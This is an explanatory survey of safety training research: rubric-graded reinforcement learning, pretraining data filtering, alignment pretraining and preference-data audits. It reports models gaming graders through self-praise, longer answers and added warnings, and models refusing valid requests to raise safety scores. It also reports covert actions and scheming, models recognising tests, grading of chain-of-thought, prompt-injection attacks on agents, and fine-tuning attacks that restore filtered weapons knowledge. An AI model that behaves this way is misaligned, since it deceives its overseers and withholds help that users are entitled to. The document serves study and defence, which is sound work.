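Some grading errors are consistent preferences, for example for long answers or a flattering tone, and a policy can learn to satisfy them. Real graders have many such preferences at once, which makes it hard to trace a change in the policy to one of them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted one known preference at a time:

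training reward = ordinary grader's score + 0.5 × b,

where b is 1 if the answer has the chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The four features were particular words, a fixed format, phrases of blessing and explicit self-praise. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on two datasets, one for following instructions and one for healthcare, with each feature in turn.

In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bonus, and the total reward kept climbing while the ordinary score stalled or fell. On the instruction-following data, this began around step 116 for particular words, step 301 for the format and step 478 for self-praise. Wang and colleagues explain this order using the first 60 steps. Answers with the favoured words were slightly more likely than others to do the task well, so training reinforced the words along with the good answers. Answers that praised themselves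 were more often bad, so the policy took longer to learn to exploit self-praise. In the two runs without exploitation, the rewarded feature may have been too rare for the policy to find.

The damage showed up on a separate test, HealthBench, where the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without a planted preference, and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise. Some of the affected models lost little or nothing on a general chat benchmark. That benchmark also uses a language model as judge, and Wang and colleagues suspect that this judge had the same bias the policies had learned to satisfy. A bonus of 0.5 is a large, artificial incentive, so the experiment shows how this kind of reward hacking develops but not how severe it is in ordinary training.

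A fixed rubric makes the problem worse, because a trick that satisfies a criterion once will satisfy it at every later step. If many rubrics ask for a "well-organized" answer, opening with a bulleted summary may earn credit on all of them. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried removing a random 30 to 50% of the criteria at each step. The grader scores all answers to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stay comparable, and the method needs no extra grader calls.

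Researchers trained with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and checked the results with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much. When training used all the grading criteria, a policy with 8 billion parameters reached 67.5% on science questions, as scored by Claude, but then averaged 50.4% over steps 400 to 600. With about half the criteria dropped, it reached 69.8% and later averaged 57.4%. On medical questions, dropping criteria raised the later average only from 28.2% to 30.1%.

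Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. The best scores during training were about the same with and without it, so a developer who checked regularly with a strong grader and stopped at the peak would get most of the benefit without dropout.

Repeated criteria weaken the method. If three criteria express the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed together in only 12.5% of steps. Yang and colleagues therefore also tested removing similar criteria as a group, which improved the stronger grader's scores further.

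If the criterion against disallowed content were dropped at random during safety training, a dangerous answer could sometimes earn full reward. A developer would presumably make an exception for that criterion and keep it at every step.

### What the rubric leaves out

Even a grader that applies every criterion correctly can reward a worse answer if the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this on the medical model trained with the strong grader. They showed the panel answers from before and after training. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts. When it judged the answers without them, it preferred the original model's answer on 78.4%. The panel's average ratings without rubrics, from 1 to 7, were:

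| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Criteria that rewarded an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, while those that checked for errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and a longer answer has more chances both to meet a criterion and to include a false claim.

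The problem is clearest in the criteria for safety disclaimers. Answers went from satisfying 25.6% of these criteria to 60.4%, the largest gain of any category, yet the safety rating fell slightly. The policy had learned to add warnings without making its advice safer.

The overall preference for the original model should be treated with some caution. When judging without rubrics, the panel had instructions to pay special attention to factual errors and to rank a list with several mistakes below a shorter accurate answer, which favours the original model's style. No people judged these pairs, and Mahmoud and colleagues trained each model only once. They call the link between the rubric's balance and the decline a correlation because they did not train a model on a better-balanced rubric.

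They propose giving existing criteria different weights, adding criteria for specific faults, or updating the rubrics during training. Listing the faults is the hard part because a medical answer, for example, should contain a limited number of facts but can mislead in far more ways than anyone can write down. Sparrow's general rule against harm had addressed this problem by catching cases that none of the specific rules covered.

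Another approach is to write many rules and apply only those that matter to a given answer. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 write 400 safety rules and kept the 100 that overlapped least. For each pair of answers they chose the five rules with the highest values of

difference between the two answers' scores on the rule + γ × relevance of the rule to the prompt,

where γ sets how much relevance counts. A rule on which both answers score 0.8 says nothing about which is better, while one on which they score 0.9 and 0.2 says a lot. The small model that picks the rules learned from these choices. It makes a long list affordable, but it can't select a rule that nobody wrote.

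*RubricArmor* (2026) describes a way to repair defects in a rubric before reinforcement learning begins. A developer could combine this method with dropout. Other systems rewrite the criteria as the policy changes. Shan and Shao cite one that changed the criterion "Ensure mathematical accuracy" into a check for the answer 144, derived from a stated perimeter. They warn that a rubric and a policy that change together can drift from what the developer intended.

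They suggest detecting such drift by regularly rescoring a fixed set of answers and measuring how well the new scores correlate with the first ones. They haven't tested this. It could reveal changes in the rubric or the grader, but not new ways the policy exploits the grading, because the fixed answers don't contain them.

### One criterion at the expense of another

The medical model's responses became more complete but less concise. Shan and Shao call this "criterion bleeding" and give the example of a policy that raises its safety score by refusing valid requests, which makes it less helpful. Adding up weighted scores allows this because a gain on one criterion can offset a loss on another.

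OpenAI's original rules avoided part of this conflict by sorting requests into those the model should refuse and those it should answer. But neither refusing nor answering suits a request for information with both innocent and dangerous uses, like the earlier one about igniting a firework display.

OpenAI introduced safe-completion training with GPT-5. This method rewards helpful answers that stay within safety limits. If a user asks how to ignite fireworks, an answer that explains ignition in general terms and refers the user to the rules for licensed displays could score higher than either a refusal or a set of instructions.

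A simple calculation with invented scores shows why the method of combining scores matters. Suppose a grader scores safety and helpfulness from 0 to 1, and the developer either adds the two scores, counting helpfulness twice, or multiplies them.

| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Safety + 2 × helpfulness | Safety × helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 1.0 | 0.05 | 1.1 | 0.05 |
| General explanation | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
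| Dangerous instructions | 0.1 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 0.1 |

If the scores for helpfulness and safety are added, the dangerous answer ranks first because its helpfulness outweighs its lack of safety. Multiplying them puts the general explanation first, because an answer then has to do reasonably well on both. A developer could instead keep adding the scores and give helpfulness less weight, but the right weight would vary from one request to another.

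OpenAI reported from its own tests that, compared with training to refuse, the new method improved safety most on requests with both innocent and dangerous uses, and that the remaining failures were less severe. The method also relies more on the grader, which has to judge how much detail is too much, a harder task than recognising an apology.

### Letting the model read the rules

In most of these methods, the grader is given the rules, while the model being trained gets only prompts and learns from the resulting scores. This can be an inefficient way to teach written instructions. When Mahmoud and colleagues put the rubric in the untrained medical model's prompt, the panel scored its answers 0.75. The model trained with the weak grader, working without the rubric, never scored above 0.38. The comparison favors the model given the rubric, because many of the criteria include the facts an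 answer should contain. A safety policy includes much less about the right answer to a particular question, and a model can reasonably learn it in advance.

OpenAI took this approach in December 2024 with deliberative alignment. The model learns the text of the safety policy and reasons about how it applies before answering. It can then work out which part of the policy covers a borderline request, whereas earlier training relied on the request's resemblance to past examples. OpenAI reported that its reasoning models became harder to jailbreak and refused fewer harmless requests. It used the method in o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models from 2025.

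A later experiment applied the method to a different kind of rule, a written policy against scheming. In OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, an outside evaluation group, looked for covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. OpenAI then trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about the policy. Across a range of tests, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

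Rare but serious failures remained. OpenAI also warned that the models' behaviour may have improved partly because they had become better at recognising tests. The results depend on researchers being able to read and trust the models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before answering.

That dependence gives developers a reason not to grade the chain of thought. If a grader scored the reasoning, a model could earn reward by writing reasoning that looked acceptable, whatever led to its answer. Developers who read the chain of thought to find misbehaviour would then lose a useful warning. OpenAI's policy is therefore to avoid grading the chain of thought during reinforcement learning.

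In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, OpenAI disclosed that graders had seen the chain of thought in part of the training of some recent models. It kept its policy against grading the chain of thought and said it was improving its internal processes to prevent a repeat. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, a reviewer from Redwood Research, an outside safety group, examined the evidence that the mistake had not made the reasoning less useful for monitoring, and mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

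### Scoring what an agent does

An agent can do harm before it writes its final answer, for instance by deleting a file or sending private data to a stranger. *RUBAS* therefore scores the whole sequence of actions on four dimensions: which tools the agent used, what inputs it gave them, whether its reply was safe, and whether it helped the user. Each dimension has yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the agent called a required tool. If p is the weighted share of criteria met, the dimension's score is 2p − 1, which ranges from −1 to 1. The reward is a weighted average of the four scores.

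Some criteria are non-negotiable. If the agent breaks one, the dimension gets a penalty score no matter how many other criteria the agent met. This limits how far the agent can make up for a violation within that dimension, although a good score on another dimension can still offset part of the penalty.

*RUBAS* uses ordinary programs to check every criterion except whether the agent refused, which a language model judges. The policy therefore has fewer chances to exploit the language model's judgment, but it can still exploit the reward. For example, it might leave out its reasoning as a shortcut to meeting the safety criteria, so *RUBAS* subtracts 0.6 when the final reply has no reasoning. Because this penalty depends only on whether the reasoning exists, it puts no direct pressure on what the reasoning contains.

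The training set had 2,353 tasks, of which 2,000 were harmful, 235 were ambiguous and 118 were harmless. The table compares methods on two versions of Qwen3, an open model. Risk is the average score on four tests of unsafe behaviour, so lower is better. Tool use is the score on a test of calling functions correctly.

| Training | Risk, 8 billion parameters | Tool use | Risk, 14 billion parameters | Tool use |
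|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 52.7% | 83.7% | 54.8% | 85.3% |
| Fixed reward formula | 24.2% | 80.8% | 26.4% | 81.2% |
| Safety classifier as reward | 26.0% | 79.2% | 27.7% | 82.3% |
| Preference pairs | 37.6% | 60.7% | 11.8% | 0.2% |
| *RUBAS* | 15.9% | 79.5% | 24.8% | 82.5% |

The rubric clearly helped the smaller model. On the larger model, it was only 1.6 points better than the fixed formula, which checks little more than whether the agent refused and which tools it used. Attacks that put malicious instructions directly in the prompt still succeeded against that model 78% of the time. Training on preference pairs gave the larger model the lowest risk score, but only because it left the model almost unable to use tools.

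On a third model, GLM-4.7-Flash, *RUBAS* reduced average risk from 37.1% to 28.2%, while the fixed formula and the safety classifier left the model unable to call tools correctly.

### Who supervises the grader

When OpenAI published its rules in 2024, it acknowledged that handing safety judgements to a model reduces human supervision and that a biased grader can pass its bias on to the policy. Wang and colleagues' planted preferences show how readily a policy can pick up such a bias.

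Human raters are biased too, as the research on sycophancy found. But different people make different mistakes, some of which cancel out, while a single grader model may make the same mistake on every answer until a developer finds and corrects it.

The usual reply to the objection is that people still write the rules and audit the grader, which was true of OpenAI's 2024 method but is less true of some later systems. GPT-4 wrote the rules for Li and colleagues. For *RUBAS*, GPT-5.1 followed human templates and guidelines to write the tasks, the simulated environments and the criteria for each task. When a model both writes and applies the rules, a human audit has to cover the rules as well as the grading.

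Shan and Shao warn that a rubric may make the biases of a culture or an institution look like an objective standard, and that the choice of weights can hide whose view prevails. Publishing the rubric and its weights would at least let outsiders object to particular lines.

Graded rules are also hard to apply consistently across languages. Whether a reply is "respectful" in Japanese or Korean, for example, depends on forms of address that have no close English equivalent. Shan and Shao cite a study that found the consistency of model graders across languages to be about 0.3, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A developer that audits its grader only in English therefore knows little about how it scores replies in other languages.

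Human auditors are more likely to find a grader's faults in answers from late in training, especially those the grader scored highest. GPT-4o-mini looked only slightly worse than the panel when experts checked its grading of ordinary answers, but its faults became serious once a policy had trained against it.

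## Filtering the text a model is pretrained on

A policy can learn to exploit a grader because it is trained to get high scores from that grader. A pretraining filter avoids this problem because developers apply it before they train the model. But the filter can still miss text the developer wanted to exclude or remove text the model needed, and fully correcting either mistake requires pretraining again.

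### How a filter works

Developers start by defining the unwanted content. OpenAI's filter for GPT-4 targeted erotic writing, while many recent experiments target a body of knowledge, such as biology relevant to weapons. Researchers often use a stand-in topic, such as medicine as a whole, because small research models perform too poorly on weapons topics for a test to be informative.

Developers next collect labelled examples from experts or a strong language model, and use them to train a classifier that scores documents, typically between 0 and 1. A pretraining corpus has hundreds of millions of documents, so the classifier has to be small, and developers may first use a simple word search to select which documents it scores. They then choose a threshold above which documents are flagged. A lower threshold catches more unwanted text but also flags more ordinary text.

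Developers can redact or rewrite flagged documents instead of removing them. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) mentions redaction as well as removal, so a page can stay in the corpus without the personal details on it. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) uses a model to rewrite harmful text. One of its prompts is for turning a passage into a conversation between a parent and a child, in which the parent explains why some of the ideas are sensitive. Every statement in the conversation has to be safe even out of context.

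Researchers measure the effect of filtering by training one model on the filtered corpus and another on the original. They usually add other text to the filtered corpus to restore its original size, so that a shortage of text can't explain any difference between the models. They then test both models on the unwanted subject, on harmless subjects close to it, and on unrelated subjects.

### Why rare text is hard to filter

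Suppose 1,000 documents in a corpus of 1,000,000 are harmful. A filter catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It removes 950 harmful documents and 9,990 harmless ones, and leaves 50 harmful ones. Only about 9% of what it removes is harmful, because harmless documents are much more common.

The table compares this filter with two hypothetical alternatives. One has a lower threshold, so it catches 99% of the harmful documents but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. The other sends everything the original filter flags to a second classifier, which confirms 98% of the harmful documents it receives and clears 90% of the harmless ones.

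| Filter | Harmful removed | Harmless removed | Harmful left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 950 | 9,990 | 50 |
| Lower threshold | 990 | 49,950 | 10 |
| Original plus second classifier | 931 | 999 | 69 |

Losing only 1% of the harmless documents can still remove much of one subject, because the losses won't fall evenly. If the corpus has 20,000 documents on ordinary biology and all the false alarms come from them, the original filter deletes half of them.

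A classifier's published accuracy can hide this problem. Researchers often report an F1 score, which combines recall (the share of harmful documents caught) and precision (the share of flagged documents that are harmful). The original filter has an F1 of 0.97 on a test set of 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless documents, but only 0.16 on the full corpus.

In *If It's Nice, Do It Twice*, Young (2026) proposes training a model on the filtered corpus and using that model to filter the corpus again. If the first round removes 80% of the harmful text and the second removes half of the remainder, 90% is gone. But the first filter classified the remaining documents as harmless, so the second has to detect something the first did not. Each round can also remove more good text, and Young has not tested the idea.

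### Keeping a model ignorant of dangerous biology

Filtering matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and retrain, because their developers can't suspend an account or block an answer. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether filtering could prevent a model from learning biology relevant to weapons, even when somebody later tried to train it on the subject.

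The filter had two stages. First, a program searched the corpus for technical terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on the subject. About 92% of the documents in the main corpus contained too few of these terms to need further checks, so they were kept. Second, a small classifier, fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents, was used to identify which of the others to remove.

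The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, one of them on the unfiltered corpus. For the strong filter, they skipped the classifier and deleted every document that the word list flagged, which removed 8.4% of the main corpus and 9.4% of the higher-quality text used for the last 50 billion tokens. For the weak filter, they used the classifier only in that last phase, which reduced the removals there to 5.0%. So they filtered the first 500 billion tokens for both models with the word list alone, preferring to remove too much rather than miss something.

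O'Brien and colleagues measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test with four options per question. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, when guessing should score 25%, so they made two stricter versions. One dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and the other scored each option separately so that the model couldn't compare them.

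The unfiltered model scored above 50% on the original test. The filtered models did no better than chance when the researchers graded answers separately, and they scored lower than the unfiltered model on the stricter multiple-choice version. Circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, lowered scores on that version further. Filtering caused no apparent loss on tests of common sense, reading and knowledge outside biology.

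The filter's main advantage was its resistance to attack by further training. The researchers trained the models on the specialist documents that had supplied the word list, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood this far better than models protected by circuit breaking alone. Earlier defences of this kind had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Even harmless further training, on Wikipedia text, quickly undid circuit breaking, but the filtered models still lacked knowledge of the subject afterwards.

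Still, 300 million tokens is only about 0.05% of what each model saw in pretraining, and the attack took 17 hours on two GPUs. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could run many more. They argue that good training material would be harder to get than computing time, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. But an attacker might get around this by running a similar filter over public web text and keeping what it flags. As a precaution, the researchers did not release the documents they removed.

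Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking made them worse at this, but every defence failed when an attacker combined further training with the abstract. This matters for any model that can search the web, although a person who can find the right paper already has much of what the model would add. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that providers of closed models could make use of this weakness by giving only trusted users access to a database of sensitive material.

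The researchers also tried training models on deliberately false biology, in addition to filtering out the real information. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions. The researchers suspect that the fake documents taught the models enough of the subject's vocabulary to guess better.

### Anthropic's filter for weapons knowledge

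Also in August 2025, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reported an experiment at Anthropic on filtering out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The experiment compared six ways of detecting harmful documents, from matching a list of names to asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet whether a document violated a written policy.

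The researchers had no labelled documents, so they had models write some. The harmless examples were answers to ordinary chemistry and biology questions, and the harmful ones were a helpful-only model's answers to WMDP questions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was best at telling them apart, with an F1 of 0.96, but running it over a whole corpus would have cost too much. A much smaller fine-tuned model scored 0.94, and the researchers used that instead.

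The researchers also had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check the documents that the small model flagged. The resulting model knew slightly more about weapons than one trained with no filter, even though the combination should have been more precise. They suggest that real web pages differ from the synthetic documents used to rank the classifiers. This result is a good reason to judge a filter by the model trained on the filtered data rather than by the classifier's score.

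Chen and colleagues trained pairs of models from scratch at several thresholds. At their chosen threshold of 0.939, accuracy on the WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since random guessing scores 25%, they express this as the share of above-chance performance that the filter removed:

1 − (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33, or 33%.

Scores on general knowledge, natural science, prose, code and mathematics did not fall significantly. But the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above chance, so the 33% reduction was a drop of 2.9 points, and two thirds of the measured knowledge remained. The researchers drew on WMDP both to choose the classifier and to test the models, so the filter may work less well on dangers that those questions don't cover. They did not test whether further training would restore the lost knowledge.

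### Filtering words instead of documents

Deleting whole documents discards useful text, such as the rest of a long farming article that has one paragraph about a pathogen. It can also miss short passages that a model can still learn from. OpenAI's GPT-2, for example, picked up some basic French from scattered phrases in English pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens, with medicine as the subject to remove and biology as the related subject to keep.

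Their classifier had to judge each token in context, because a word like "virus" can be a medical term or a computer security term. They tried two treatments of flagged tokens, and in both, the model wasn't trained to predict them. The first left the tokens in the text for the model to read, while the second replaced them with a placeholder.

For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced the model's ability in biology less than filtering documents did. This advantage grew with model size. In the largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, replacing tokens left the model as poor at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. For filtering documents, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models scored near chance on medical exams and wrote nonsense about health, such as that bone cysts are a type of bacteria.

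The results were sensitive to wrong labels. But even a poor classifier could make a useful filter if Rathi and Radford lowered its threshold, which meant more false alarms but fewer misses, and trained the model with enough computing power. The experiment used a harmless subject and fairly small models, so the factor of 7,000 may not hold for weapons knowledge.

### Why toxic text is a different problem

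Filtering works less reliably on insults, or on a model's willingness to help with harmful requests. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems more effective against broad areas of knowledge than against narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because a technical fact is precise and appears in few documents, so a model that never sees those documents can't easily work it out. But insulting somebody takes only everyday words and a hostile tone, which a model can learn from text that no filter would remove.

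*No Safe Dose* (2026) found something similar in image generators. One model trained on data with no images flagged as unsafe still produced unsafe images 16.6% of the time. Fine-tuning it on only safe images raised the rate to 25.3%. Language models may behave differently, but the experiment shows that removing examples of an output doesn't guarantee that a model can't produce it.

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reported that filtering out toxic text made a model less likely to write such text but also worse at identifying it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, asked whether being worse at identifying toxic text makes a model's later safety training harder. They trained models with about 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. The posts made up between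 0% and 25% of the corpus.

As expected, the forum posts made the untreated models more toxic. But after most treatments, the model trained with 10% forum text was the less toxic one. The table shows toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts. "Steering" means shifting the model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity while it writes.

| Treatment after pretraining | ToxiGen, clean text | ToxiGen, 10% forum | RealToxicityPrompts, clean text | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% forum |
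|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Direct preference optimization | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

Li and colleagues attribute this to how models store concepts. A model represents more concepts than it has separate internal directions, so rare concepts share a direction with unrelated ones. If toxicity is rare in the corpus, suppressing it disturbs other abilities. More toxic examples give toxicity a clearer direction of its own. In support of this, simple classifiers reading the model's internal activity detected toxicity about one percentage point more accurately when the corpus included forum posts.

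Strong steering damaged the forum-trained model's general language ability more than the clean model's, so it looks better in the table than it is. At settings that did about equal damage, the forum-trained model with medium steering scored 8.2 on ToxiGen, against 19.8 for the clean model with strong steering. The clean model was slightly better on RealToxicityPrompts, at 13.3 against 14.3. The result for direct preference optimization is more persuasive, because that is a standard training method and the two models ended with almost equal language ability.

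Exposure to forum text may also have helped against jailbreaks. With strong steering, an automated attack succeeded on 38.5% of prompts against the forum-trained model and 46% against the clean one. The difference is 15 of 200 prompts, which could be chance.

Developers still have reason to filter out some abuse, because in most of the tests the benefit shrank once forum text passed 10 or 15% of the corpus. Li and colleagues say that developers have to find the right amount by experiment. Rewriting harmful text, as in *Safety Pretraining*, is a compromise, because the model still learns what the harmful idea is, but from text that explains what is wrong with it. O'Brien and colleagues tested models from that project and found that variants trained on filtered text did not consistently resist further training better than unfiltered ones.

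Filtering knowledge out of the pretraining text does not necessarily make a model harder to control. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model pretrained on text with medical tokens replaced refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. But the model pretrained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

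Rathi and Radford suggest that the first model only had to distinguish familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That is easier than recognising toxicity, which combines familiar words in hostile ways. But the filtered models had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could teach such a model to refuse a whole subject but would struggle to make it answer questions about one branch and refuse those about another.

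### Adding text about good behaviour

A developer can also change what a model learns from a corpus by adding text to it. Web text includes a lot of writing about AI systems that deceive people or seize power, and a model trained to act as an AI assistant may imitate them. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training models the same size as O'Brien's on corpora that differed in their text about AI.

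Their test had 4,174 questions, each offering an AI assistant one acceptable action and one tempting but harmful one. For example, an assistant designing its successor could make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly make it follow the assistant's own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote some of the questions from articles and others from textbooks. For every article question, the researchers generated thousands of documents, including news reports and stories, in which an AI faced a similar choice. They generated none for the textbook questions, so these test whether the effect spreads to questions without matching documents.

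| Pretraining corpus | Harmful choices, article questions | Harmful choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added text on AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added text on AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Choosing randomly between the two options would give 50%, so the unfiltered model only weakly preferred the acceptable action on the article questions. Filtering strengthened that preference, but adding good examples strengthened it much more. The added stories often show an AI considering the harmful option and explaining why it chose otherwise, whereas the filtered model had seen hardly any AI in such a situation.

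The difference persisted after supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model made the harmful choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with good examples. The model that had read about badly behaved AI also made fewer harmful choices than the unfiltered one, which fits Li and colleagues' result for toxicity.

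Tice and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as small. Adding the text throughout pretraining lowered average scores on seven benchmarks from 49% to 45%, but the score on one test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 66% to 55%. They trained each model only once, so some of these drops may be due to chance. The bigger uncertainty is whether a model's quiz answers predict what it does as an agent. They also used no reinforcement learning in later training. In a separate experiment, narrow training on unsafe data still made a model misbehave more broadly, despite the added text.

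Adding the text only in the last 1% of the base model's training worked almost as well as using it throughout. After further training, models given the text late made harmful choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for models given it throughout. A developer could therefore try this on an existing base model.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied when to introduce the rewritten text from *Safety Pretraining*, which several of them co-wrote. They also added examples of refusals and, in some runs, a marker that labels harmful passages. Their models had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens. One model received the interventions from the start. The others began on safe text only and received the interventions after 20% or 60% of the tokens, or never.

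With ordinary text generation, base models were safest when the interventions started at 20% or 60%. The model trained only on safe text throughout was the least safe. After further training on school mathematics, which can weaken safety behaviour, starting at 20% gave the best result.

The answer changed when the researchers used the marker during generation. Their procedure keeps several possible continuations and drops those after which the model is most likely to produce the marker. This worked best when the marker was present from the beginning, probably because the model had more practice linking it to harmful text. Starting earlier also meant that the model saw more of the special text, so the experiment doesn't fully separate timing from quantity. But seeing more of it didn't always make the model safer, so quantity can't explain the whole pattern.

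### Dual-use text and the price of a mistake

The hardest documents to classify are useful to both honest and malicious readers. A paper on how viruses enter cells may help a vaccine developer or someone trying to make a virus more infectious. In Anthropic's experiment, an overly aggressive filter reduced the model's performance most in chemistry and biology. Young suggests showing such documents to the model less often instead of deleting them. This could preserve more useful knowledge, but the model would also learn some of the dangerous material whose absence made O'Brien and colleagues' models hard to retrain.

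Young also points out that harmless documents can be dangerous in combination. A chemistry textbook, a hardware catalogue and a guide to logistics might each pass a filter, yet together help somebody make a weapon. A filter that scores one document at a time can't detect this. A more capable model is presumably better at combining information from different documents, so a filter that works well for a small model may protect a larger one less well.

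Removing too much text is also easier to repair than missing harmful text. If a filter removed too much biology, a developer can put the text back and continue training, though the resistance to relearning that hinders attackers may slow this down too. If the filter missed harmful text, methods for removing the knowledge after pretraining are fragile. Rathi and Radford needed only a thirteenth as much training data to reverse one such method as to restore medical knowledge to their largest model trained with replaced tokens.

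Running the filter takes much less computation than repeating the training. O'Brien and colleagues' classifier used less than 1% of the computation that training did, although the whole filtering run took 80 GPUs a day and a half. One of Tice and colleagues' training runs took about 20,000 GPU hours, and the base model for DeepSeek R1 took 140 times as many. Testing a filter on small models first reduces the risk of having to retrain, but Rathi and Radford couldn't use exam questions to tell whether filtering had worked on their smaller models, which had learned too little medicine. A mistake confined to the last phase of training takes less computation to fix. In O'Brien and colleagues' setup, that phase was about 9% of training, and a developer could repeat it from a saved copy of the model.

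Outsiders can rarely check how well commercial filters work. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful text, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much, or how they tested the result. The Beam report lists duplicates, sexual content and personal information as the categories filtered, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future training data.

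## Checking the data used after pretraining

The datasets used after pretraining are much smaller than the pretraining corpus, so developers can check them more closely. The research institute Ai2 trained its open language model OLMo 2 on 378,341 preference pairs, few enough for another model to check every one. If developers find a mistake, they only have to repeat the later training to fix it.

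The simplest fault in the data is a wrong label, such as one that marks help with a crime as better than a refusal. Sometimes counterexamples are missing, as when OpenAI's annotators supplied too few bad refusals. The preferred answers may also share a feature that nobody meant to reward, such as emojis or flattery, or somebody may have tampered with the data. A reader can spot a wrong label in a single pair of answers, but has to compare many pairs to find missing counterexamples and unintended patterns.

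Researchers can check data before training by predicting what a model will learn from it. This can prevent a fault from reaching the model, but the predicted change may never happen. They can also check the data after training, by tracing a change in the model's behaviour back to particular examples. This explains a change that did happen, but by then the developer has already paid for the training run.

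### What a preference dataset rewards

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) analysed seven public datasets without deciding in advance what to look for. They converted each answer in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and subtracted one list from the other. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network, to break these differences down into a few recognisable features. It learned 32 features for each dataset, about four of which were active in any one pair. A language model read the pairs in which each feature was strongest and wrote a short description of it, such as "uses emojis".

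To find out which features people preferred, they fitted

probability that the rater chooses answer A = σ(α + β × z + γ × ℓ).

Here z measures how much more of the feature is in answer A than in answer B, and ℓ is the difference in their lengths. The numbers α, β and γ are fitted, and β shows how strongly the feature predicts the choice. The formula includes length because raters often prefer longer answers, so any feature common in long answers would otherwise look popular.

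On LMArena, a public site where users compare two chatbots' answers, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, the largest effect in that dataset. In the examples where refusal was strongest, refusing was usually correct and the other answer was often unsafe. In Anthropic's preference data, going along with a violent or illegal request lowered the chance of winning by 14 points. Many developers mix the two datasets, which partly trains the model towards opposite goals.

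Movva and colleagues then reversed the labels on the 1,000 LMArena pairs where this feature was strongest and trained a small reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing scores 25%, and its scores on other subjects did not change significantly. They did not train a chatbot with this reward model. The reversed labels contradict what the users wanted, so the developer has to choose the safety policy that this repair enforces.

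The same labels affect how people compare finished models, because LMArena ranks chatbots by its users' votes. After Movva and colleagues reversed the unsafe votes, the Elo scores of 16 of 30 models changed by at least 50 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose by 112.

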